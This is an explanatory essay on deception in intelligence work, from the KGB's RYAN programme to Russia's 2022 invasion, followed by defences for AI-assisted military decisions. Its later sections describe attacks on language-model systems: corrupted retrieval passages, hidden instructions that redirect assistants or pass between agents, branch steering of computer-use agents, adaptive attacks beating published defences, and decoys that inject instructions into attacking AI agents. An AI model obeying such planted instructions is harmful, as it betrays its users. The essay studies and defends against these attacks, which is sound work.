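In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a programme called RYAN to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. The name came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made public in 2015, describes in detail the computer model behind RYAN and the reports that officers abroad had to send.

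The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers, using military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It set American strength at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. About 200 KGB employees fed in new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

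The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and the model seemed to turn a confusing question into a number. Modern decision aids have a similar appeal. But a score of 45 could not show whether the United States wanted to attack. KGB analysts had assumed, before the computer ran, that they could infer American intentions from American strength.

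KGB stations abroad had to look for signs of an attack and report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The Board lists some of the places officers in London had to watch, including banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) adds that they were also to watch for secretaries arriving early or late, full car parks at government buildings and museums closing. One officer in London reported a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked about blood drives. In March 1984 Moscow praised this report as especially interesting.

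That month the London station also sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, and thought the station's own alarming reports might be partly to blame. The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

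The KGB could have checked how often its warning signs appeared in peacetime. Miles reports that the final list, which Warsaw Pact services completed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a modest 2 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any two-week period. An officer would then expect 292 × 0.02, or about six, false signs per report. If the signs were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.98²⁹², about 0.3 per cent, so a diligent officer would nearly always have something alarming to send.

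The United States may have made the problem worse. The Board quotes the FBI as noting that American agencies had used double agents to pass Moscow material about military programmes that could suggest a plan to strike first. The agencies were presumably trying to mislead Moscow about something else or to make the agents credible. An initiator that doesn't know what the target already fears can therefore push it towards a decision that nobody wants.

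### How close did the danger come?

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Board found that Soviet forces reacted in ways previously seen only in real crises. For example, they moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and grounded nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The Board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently" put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

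The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years trying to get the review released, says the review shows that the war scare was real. Miles disputes that war was close. In records from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other former Soviet allies, he found no sign that leaders there or in Moscow thought the exercise concealed an attack, or that they considered striking first. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

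Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYAN were still to come. A Stasi note (1984) records five days of talks with KGB experts on the RYAN "problem" in August 1984. According to Miles, the claim that RYAN set off an alarm during the exercise depends on the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

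The KGB's archives remain closed, and Miles admits that its allies' files are an imperfect substitute. The Board was also more cautious than some later accounts. It wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge, that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, and that nothing tied the computer model to military plans. The evidence supports the claim that some Soviet forces took unusual precautions, but not that Soviet leaders were about to launch missiles. The harm done by asking for alarming reports is better established, because it doesn't depend on how the leaders reacted to them.

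In 1984, American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war and that statements to the contrary were propaganda. The suspicion was reasonable, since a show of fear might lead Washington to delay new missiles, which would be reflexive control. But the Board objected that the analysts had explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to estimate how likely each main explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

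Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the fear is genuine. Wrongly dismissing it would do 100 units of harm, and wrongly believing it would do 5. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 from dismissing it and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from believing it, so restraint makes sense even though the fear is probably fake. But an opponent who knows about this calculation has a reason to pretend to be afraid.

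### 2022: a deceiver with bad reports

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it tried to steer Ukrainian attention towards the Donbas. But its own planners wrongly assumed that Ukraine's government would fall or flee within days. Wadenstrom traces this mistake partly to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which had greatly expanded its department for Ukraine and recruited agents and potential collaborators there. The FSB also reported on how well this work was going, and officers who had spent years and large sums on a network would have been reluctant to report that it was useless.

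Reports about Russia's own army had a similar fault. Wadenstrom compares them with *pripiski*, the Soviet habit of padding production figures. In the 1980s, investigators found that officials in Uzbekistan had been reporting cotton that nobody had grown for years. Many people knew the figures were false, but everyone had a reason to pass them upwards. Russian units in 2022 likewise had soldiers and working vehicles on paper that they lacked in the field.

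Small exaggerations add up quickly. If a unit has 60 per cent of its soldiers, and each of four levels of command raises the figure it receives by a tenth, the top level reads

60 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 88 per cent.

No single officer has told a large lie, and an inspector who compared only neighbouring levels would find differences that look like rounding.

The Kremlin could have compared the FSB's assessment with reports from people whose budgets and careers did not depend on what they reported. It could have counted soldiers and started engines in units chosen at random. It could also have asked what each supposed collaborator had already done, because a promise to act after an invasion could not be tested beforehand.

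Wadenstrom, a commentator writing from secondary sources, says it is hard to establish exactly how the false picture arose. The services may have told Putin what he wanted to hear, local agents may have exaggerated their importance, or Putin may have ignored reports that contradicted his views. The bad information didn't make failure certain. If Russian troops had held the airport at Hostomel, near Kyiv, and flown in reinforcements, the first days might have gone very differently. But the plan was much riskier than the planners seem to have realised.

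### Looking for what does not fit

The American political scientist Barton Whaley, who with Bell divided deception into hiding the true and showing the false, thought a careful target could in principle detect any deception. Neither the hiding nor the showing can match reality in every respect, so each deception leaves at least two incongruities, one in each part. For example, Patton's army group was supposedly strong enough to invade France, yet it stayed in Kent for weeks while the Allies struggled in Normandy.

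Such incongruities are much easier to find afterwards. Real events also contain odd details, and the RYAN officers found plenty of them during an ordinary spring in Britain. An incongruity is useful only if the analyst can say what would explain it and how often it occurs without any deception.

R. V. Jones, who headed British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, stressed that a fake is easier to detect if the target examines it in several ways at once. Suppose each of five checks on a dummy tank, such as a search for heat or tracks, has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five rely on the same photograph and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

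A 1980 CIA study, *Deception Maxims*, turned this observation into a rule it called Jones's Lemma. Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of those channels. In Fortitude, the Germans would have been harder to fool if they had also had free agents in England, but each extra captured agent made the story stronger.

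The CIA study collected ten such maxims from history, psychology and game theory. One, Magruder's Principle, is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already has than to change it. It is named after a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force back and forth to make it look larger to a Union commander who already believed he was outnumbered. Another is that people fail to notice a threat that grows by small, familiar steps, as Egypt's build-up did. A third is that a deceiver should save its best assets until the stakes are high, so a source's long record of honesty is weakest as evidence in high-stakes cases. The study also stresses accurate feedback and warns of unwanted side effects, such as those the American double agents may have had in Moscow.

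The CIA's research office was paying for wider work on deception at the time. As part of this work, *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) brought together seven contributors at the US Naval Postgraduate School. One was Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who later developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses.

### Heuer's method applied to 1973

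Heuer observed that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence that supports it, even though much of that evidence would also fit other explanations. He advised them to list all the reasonable explanations, including deception, and check how well each piece of evidence fits each one. He then advised them to try to reject explanations, and to keep the one with the least evidence against it.

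The table applies this to what Israel knew in early October 1973. Its percentages are invented and show how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis.

| Observation | If Egypt is only exercising | If Egypt is about to attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt announces an exercise | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Troops and guns gather at the canal | 90% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Soviet families leave in a hurry | 1% | 40% | 40 |

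Suppose analysts begin with a 2 per cent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 49. The announcement and the troops leave this almost unchanged. After the families leave, the odds rise to about 44 to 49, a probability of 48 per cent. An analyst who counts supporting items would see two that fit an exercise well and one that does not. Heuer's method directs attention to the families' departure, because it is the item that helps distinguish an attack from an exercise.

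The method cannot supply the probabilities, however. An analyst convinced by "the concept" might put the chance of such a departure during an exercise at 20 per cent, perhaps because of a quarrel between Cairo and Moscow, and it would no longer seem alarming. When Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method on intelligence analysts in 2019, they found at best mixed evidence that it reduced the bias it was meant to correct.

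Heuer also advised analysts not to dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, since a good deceiver leaves few. Taken too far, this advice makes suspicion impossible to disprove. An initiator that can use such suspicion to make its target reject its best sources has little need to forge false ones. In 1964 a KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected to the United States, and some CIA officers became convinced that Moscow had sent him to mislead them. The CIA held him in confinement for more than three years. Heuer at first shared the suspicion, but he later reviewed the case and concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

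### Does deception nearly always work?

In 1969 Whaley completed a study of well over a hundred military operations since 1914. He found that attackers who used deception achieved surprise in the great majority of cases, far more often than those who did not. He concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, even against victims who are skilled deceivers themselves, though he conceded that this seems to offend common sense.

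One objection is that historians seldom hear of failed deceptions. If the enemy ignores a fake radio network, both sides may leave it out of their records. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and half of them work. If historians learn about 45 of the 50 successes but only 5 of the 50 failures, they will calculate a success rate of 90 per cent instead of 50, even if they make no mistakes.

Some successes are missing as well. The British kept the Double-Cross system largely secret until Masterman published his account in 1972, three years after Whaley's study. It is hard to say how many others remain hidden. Successes are still probably more visible on balance, because victims often investigate their defeats, while nobody holds an inquiry into a deception that had no effect.

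A commander who plans a deception carefully may also have better security, timing and knowledge of the enemy. These strengths may explain some of the surprise that followed deception in Whaley's cases. Surprise is also easier to achieve than reflexive control, because an attacker can surprise an enemy without steering it to a chosen decision. Whaley's result is good evidence that deception is worth guarding against, but it doesn't show how likely any particular attempt is to work.

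### Lessons for a target

- **Check for a common origin (Fortitude).** Trace each report to the person or instrument that made the first observation, and ask whether one opponent could control them all. Agents who disagree about the weather may still have the same author.
- **Distrust confirmation of what you already believe (October 1973).** Write down what the belief depends on and what would disprove it, before a crisis starts. Then set a date to check whether those conditions still hold, because an accurate belief about an enemy can expire when he changes his mind.
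- **Do not reward alarm (RYAN).** Accept "nothing to report" as a full answer, and record how often each warning sign appears in quiet times. The 2022 invasion shows that rewarding good news is just as dangerous, so the people who build a network should not be the ones who grade it.
- **Cut the opponent's feedback (Fortitude).** Protect internal messages about which sources the staff believes, and avoid reacting to a suspicious signal where the opponent can see it. Had Berlin's comments on Garbo been unreadable, MI5 would have had to guess which parts of his story needed work.

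## Defences for AI-assisted decisions and how well they hold

A headquarters can trace reports to their origins to learn which ones are independent, but its staff still has to combine them into one estimate. The decision aid in the forgery example multiplied the odds with every report, so three forgeries raised the probability of a northern attack from 10 to 75 per cent. Other ways of combining reports limit how much a few false ones can change the estimate.

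### Medians and common origins

Suppose seven sources each estimate how many battalions the enemy has in the north. Four are honest and report 2, 3, 3 and 4. The initiator controls the other three, which all report 40. The average of the seven is about 19, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 4. If the three false reports were 400 instead, the average would rise to about 173, but the median would still be 4.

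The initiator cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports, because it controls fewer than half the sources. At least four of the seven reports are at or above the median, and at most three can be false, so at least one honest source reported that many battalions or more. By the same argument, at least one honest source reported that many or fewer. If the initiator gains a fourth source, it can set the median to any number.

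Even with three sources, the initiator has some influence. The honest reports alone have a median of 3, and the forgeries raised it to 4, which is enough to trigger the move if the staff moves the brigade when the estimate reaches 4. When the staff uses a median, the initiator would do best to act when the honest sources disagree and the staff is already close to moving the brigade.

A hidden common origin is a more serious weakness. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of seven sources. If the captures are independent, it has about a 0.3 per cent chance of capturing four or more. If all seven reports pass through one radio relay, which the enemy also has a 10 per cent chance of capturing, it has a 10 per cent chance of controlling all seven. The staff sees seven reports in both cases. It can protect itself by merging all reports that share a relay, an informant or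 an image model into one estimate, then taking the median of the resulting estimates. This wastes information if the merged reports were in fact independent.

### Combining documents

A language model can't take the median of patrol reports, but developers can build something similar. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method, RobustRAG. Normally a model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one malicious passage can change how it treats the rest. RobustRAG makes the model answer the question from each passage separately. One version then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords and asks the model for a final answer based on the others.

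For some questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's final answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew the method. With one malicious passage among ten, the proof covered about 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short written answers. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of two published attacks, which had reached more than 90 per cent, to 15 per cent or less.

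*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster method. It takes eight passages, forms every group of three, and represents each group as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, and the model answers from the group at the ball's centre. The table shows how Mistral-7B, a small model, performed on three question sets when a fifth of the retrieved passages were malicious. The response times come from a separate test.

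| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Correct answers under attack | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18–48% | 17–33% | Not reported |
| RobustRAG | 9–24% | 56–66% | 26–27 seconds |
| PRA-RAG | 1–3% | 37–63% | About 6 seconds |

PRA-RAG did worst on questions that require connecting several facts, where it got 37 per cent right and RobustRAG got 56 per cent. Judging where an enemy will attack is more like these questions than like looking up a name. PRA-RAG's guarantee also lapses if two of eight passages are malicious, even though the other six are clean. The guarantee requires that most groups of three passages contain no malicious passage. Eight passages make 56 such groups, of which 35 are clean if one passage is malicious, but only 20 if two are.

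All such methods need enough honest evidence. Xiang and colleagues point out that if malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes documents that look like outliers, also assumes an honest majority. If the store holds only three genuine reports about a river ford, three forgeries are enough to remove that majority. RAGSentinel held up against attackers who knew its whole design, but its developers have not solved the problem of attackers who can directly query the model it uses to compare documents.

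An honest majority can also be wrong. The first patrol's report of tanks in the south will contradict a dozen older reports, and software that discards outliers may discard the only true warning. *GuardRAG*, by contrast, looks for suspicious clusters of similar documents, so it may delete honest reports that closely agree and miss a forgery that resembles few other documents.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a method that produces a candidate answer from each retrieved document and then searches again for evidence about each candidate. In the example, the second search would look for other signs of tanks in the south before the system answered. An initiator could plant supporting documents for that search too, but it would have to anticipate more questions and keep more forgeries consistent.

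### What a signature proves

A headquarters can make forgery harder by requiring proof of where each image came from. A drone's camera can hold a secret number, called a private key, and use it to compute a digital signature for each image. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. A valid signature proves that a device with that key signed exactly this image. Checking signatures stops an intruder from altering an image on its way to the classifier or slipping an invented one into the training data.

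The signature does not prove that what the camera filmed was real. If the drone films a truck carrying a dummy bridge section, headquarters receives a validly signed picture of a decoy. A picture of a pattern painted on the truck's roof would also have a valid signature. An enemy who steals the key can sign anything. The device can also be at fault. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for one of its cameras after a user showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

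Software also has to keep track of provenance when it combines data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives anything derived from several inputs the label of the least trusted one. A summary based on a signed drone image and an anonymous social media post would count as no more reliable than the post. This strict rule prevents weak evidence from gaining authority as it moves up the chain, but it also gives many useful summaries a low rating, and a busy staff may learn to ignore the ratings.

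The headquarters can also restrict who may add documents to its store. This blocks an outsider who relies on open websites or shared folders, but the staff loses the information those sources would have provided. An adaptive initiator can still get an authorised person to add a false document. If a patrol deliberately leaves behind a forged map of a northern attack, the defender's own intelligence officer will scan it, sign the scan and file it correctly. Provenance records still help once someone recognises the forgery, because they show which assessments relied on the map.

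### Separating instructions from data

Tracking provenance can also keep text that an assistant reads from taking control of the assistant. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two language models. Suppose an officer asks for a summary of this week's reports from the northern river to be sent to the brigade commander. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the document store, has the results summarised and sends the summary. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the reports and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that breaks a rule, such as sending secret material to an outside address.

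If one of the reports contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger, the planning model never reads it, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan. This guarantee comes from the software's structure and doesn't depend on a model recognising a trick. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks such as handling email and booking travel. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in that test.

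Later tests found that CaMeL reduced usefulness more than earlier tests had shown. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on newly written cases succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But the system with CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded and the system completed 90 per cent of its tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack when its rules on data were switched on, but became much less useful. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

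*INFUSE* (2026) found that a simplified CaMeL-style gate on an agent's commands did not clearly reduce attacks. The result doesn't cover the full CaMeL system, but it suggests that developers who copy only part of the design can't count on the original guarantee.

### When one assistant instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of AI agents in which one agent hands tasks to others. On average across five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent succeeded when every agent used it. Two older models account for most of the improvement. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest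 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The attacks that still succeeded exploited the way one agent passes information to another. Suppose one assistant summarises the patrol reports and puts the summary into a request to a second assistant, which drafts orders. The first treats the reports as untrusted data, but the second trusts the summary because it arrives as part of its user's request. A hidden instruction that survives in the summary can then change the second assistant's plan, even though both assistants follow their own rules correctly.

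Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner cannot see. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. They caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL may only reflect the attacks they tested. The same could be true of other results in which no attack succeeded.

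### False data on an approved path

The planning model can write a plan that contains choices, such as "if the reports show bridging equipment in the north, recommend moving the brigade there; otherwise recommend holding it". An initiator who plants a forged report cannot add a step to this plan, but the report can make the condition true. The assistant then follows the plan as its user intended and recommends the move, which does not violate CaMeL's guarantee.

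*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Hidden instructions could no longer add actions, but a false image could still lead the agent down an approved path that the attacker preferred, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, an agent told to dismiss cookie notices might click on an advertisement that looks like one. The researchers then added redundant checks, either comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code or asking a second model, and designed attacks that exploited weaknesses in both.

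*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of integrity. Control-flow integrity means the agent takes only actions from the approved plan. Data-flow integrity means the outcome stays within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data determines which part of the plan runs. Reflexive control mainly threatens data-flow integrity, because it aims to make the target choose one of the target's own options.

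Checking the plan before it runs is a partial remedy. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a diagram of all the states it can reach, and test rules against every possible path. One of their rules forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident team. A headquarters could similarly require every path that ends in "move the reserve" to include a check against a different kind of source. The rule guarantees that the check takes place, but an initiator who controls both sources will pass it.

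### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, but a real opponent studies the defence and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had ample computing power. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden answers.

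These attackers had more resources than many real ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attackers only a few attempts and told them only whether each had worked. One filter that had blocked every attack on a fixed list still let through 28 per cent of theirs. Most of the ten defences tested either failed or made the assistant much less useful. Some that restrict what an assistant may do, instead of trying to spot malicious text, still provided protection.

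Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user asked the assistant to do whatever a document called for than when the user named the action. An officer can therefore easily reduce the risk by asking "how many bridging vehicles did patrols report at this ford?" instead of "read these reports and deal with them". *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that open-ended tasks like the latter are close to the limit of what separation can do, since the user has deliberately handed control to the document.

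### Secret and random rules

Adaptive attackers benefit from predictable behaviour, so a headquarters can try to be less predictable. The overloaded officer, for example, can check only 15 of 30 recommendations an hour. If he always checks the 15 with the highest priority, an initiator who knows this can put its forgeries among the lower-priority ones, and all of them will pass. If he picks 15 at random, each forgery passes 60 per cent of the time, as before. Random checks are most effective against deceptions that need several forgeries to pass. A plan that needs three separate forgeries to pass succeeds only 0.6³, or 22 per cent, of the time.

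The headquarters could also keep several image models and choose one at random for each scene. Attacks often transfer poorly between models, as the Go experiments showed, so a pattern that works against one may not work against another. Developers would have to test and maintain every model, and some would be less accurate than the best one. An initiator can still look for a pattern that works against all of them, or use a good decoy, whose effect does not depend on which model is chosen.

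Secrecy about how a decision aid works helps only until the details leak, which can happen when officers change posts or the enemy captures equipment. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows a system's design, and they keep secret only a key that is easy to replace. Similarly, a decision aid should still work if its design leaks, and staff should be able to change its secret parts quickly, such as the threshold at which agreement between reports becomes suspicious.

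### Noticing behaviour that does not fit

A headquarters could also use Alon and colleagues' method of turning cautious when the enemy's behaviour fits no type it knows. In the earlier example, genuine reports point north at most 60 per cent of the time, so the chance of ten genuine reports all pointing north is at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Such agreement is unlikely whether the enemy plans a northern or a southern attack, so the staff can stop trusting the estimate and switch to a cautious plan without knowing who is deceiving them or why.

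Such an alarm will also go off by mistake. A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each week means a 41 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Each false alarm takes up time and makes the staff less likely to believe the next alarm. An initiator who knows roughly where the threshold lies can mix in a few contrary reports, as in the earlier example of four forgeries pointing north and one pointing south. The alarm still restricts the initiator, because a realistic-looking mix of reports moves the estimate less than ten reports in perfect agreement would.

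### Judging before seeing the advice

Officers could form their own view before the aid shows its recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make users think for themselves, including having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Officers may therefore find ways around the most effective designs.

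Making a judgement before seeing the aid's answer is not enough by itself. In the simulated drone strikes, people gave their own answer first, and most still reversed it when a robot disagreed at random. The image had disappeared by then, so they had no evidence to consult. A headquarters can do better by having the officer write down his judgement and the evidence for it. If the aid disagrees, he can ask which piece of evidence accounts for the difference.

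Human review also takes time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. Operation Epic Fury's 13,000 targets averaged about 340 a day. At ten minutes each, one stage of review would take 57 hours a day, or about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. An army of that size could supply those officers without serious difficulty, but delays when many targets arrive together are a greater problem. A reviewer who sees only the aid's own summary also adds little, however long he takes.

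### Trials of competing hypotheses

Heuer's method of listing rival explanations is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but trials have given mixed results. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that the method reduced this bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel had 50 intelligence analysts work on a problem with or without the method. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

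In a related 2018 study, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall. The researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. None of these trials was designed to test analysts against a live deceiver. Averaging would do little against one, because analysts who all read the same forged reports share the same error.

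### Red teams

A red team plays the opponent and attacks a plan or system to expose its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) warn that officers who train against scripted enemies may learn to beat the exercise rather than to face an opponent who adapts. Good red teams need experienced people and long preparation, so they propose that AI play some of the opponents, but they do not report a trial.

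The twelve-defence study is better evidence for the general idea, because adaptive attackers found weaknesses that the defences' own developers had missed. To test for reflexive control, a red team would have to attack the whole decision pipeline and try to get a real staff to send the brigade to a place the team had chosen. Fooling the classifier would be only a step towards that. A red team drawn from the same headquarters may share the staff's assumptions, while an outside team needs access to secrets that it could leak.

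### Choosing an action that loses little

Sometimes a commander can't tell whether the picture is false but can choose an action that works tolerably well either way. Suppose he can send the brigade north, keep it in the south, or place it at a central crossroads, where it could reach either sector, but late. The table gives his loss in each case, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Position of the brigade | Attack in the north | Attack in the south |
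|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 100 |
| Central crossroads | 30 | 30 |
| South | 100 | 0 |

After the three suspicious reports, the aid puts the probability of a northern attack at 75 per cent. If the reports are forgeries, the probability is still 10 per cent. Let *c* be the chance that they are forgeries. The expected loss from going north is

(1 − *c*) × 25 + *c* × 90 = 25 + 65*c*.

The expected loss from staying in the south is 75 − 65*c*, and at the crossroads it is always 30.

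| Chance that the reports are forgeries | North | Crossroads | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| 10% | 31.5 | 30 | 68.5 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 80% | 77 | 30 | 23 |

If the commander fully trusts the reports, he should go north. The crossroads is the best choice if he puts the chance of forgery between about 8 and 69 per cent, so he doesn't need to prove that anyone is deceiving him before choosing it. When the reports are genuine, choosing the crossroads earns him 5 points less on average than going north.

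The central position is also better than tossing a coin between north and south, which has an expected loss of 50 wherever the attack comes. If the crossroads were so remote that choosing it meant a loss of 60 in either case, the coin would be safer against an enemy who could predict the commander's choice. Random choice is therefore most useful when no good compromise exists.

An adaptive opponent can exploit caution too. If it plans to attack in the north, it may prefer the brigade to be at the crossroads rather than in its path. It could plant a few clumsy forgeries to make the commander doubt his true reports, raising his loss from 0 to 30. The cautious choice still limits how much the opponent can gain by steering him, since a loss of 30 is much better for him than a loss of 100.

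### Deceiving the deceiver

Defenders of computer networks also use deception. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2020) surveys methods such as honeypots, which are decoy computers. An intruder who attacks a honeypot wastes time and reveals their methods. A defender can also store fake passwords beside the real ones, so that trying a fake one sets off an alarm. The intruder may believe the deception, suspect it or see through it, and the defender has to work out which from the intruder's behaviour. Researchers have built a tool that detects one kind of decoy, and an intruder could use it too.

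The Tularosa experiment, whose main results Ferguson-Walter and colleagues published in 2021, tested decoys on more than 130 professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the testers that it might. The testers' behaviour changed most when the network had decoys and the researchers had warned them. The warning evidently did not ruin the deception, perhaps because it gave the testers reason to doubt the real computers as well. A defender may therefore gain by announcing that some of its systems are fake.

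AI attackers can be vulnerable to prompt injection from their targets. In 2024 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, which lures an attacking language model to a decoy service and plants instructions there that disrupt the attack. They reported that it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. That year, Palisade Research put a honeypot with similar traps on the public internet for about three months. It recorded about 8 million hacking attempts, but only eight seemed to come from AI agents. Leading models have since become much better at resisting injected instructions, so the Mantis result may not hold against them. A decoy that contains only plausible false data doesn't rely on prompt injection.

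The headquarters could also use reflexive control against the initiator. Once it has recognised the three forged reports, it could send a column of empty trucks north in daylight, where the initiator's drones will see it, and keep the brigade hidden in the south. The initiator would conclude that its signals had worked and attack a sector it believed was weak. The headquarters would face the usual difficulties of reflexive control. It would have to know what the initiator is watching and will do next, and an initiator that suspects a trick may wait.

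Lu, Wang and Zhao also warn that a deception can confuse the defender's own users. A neighbouring unit might see the trucks and rely on a brigade that isn't there. The decision aid would record a northern move that never took place, and the next version of the model may learn from that record unless someone labels it as staged.
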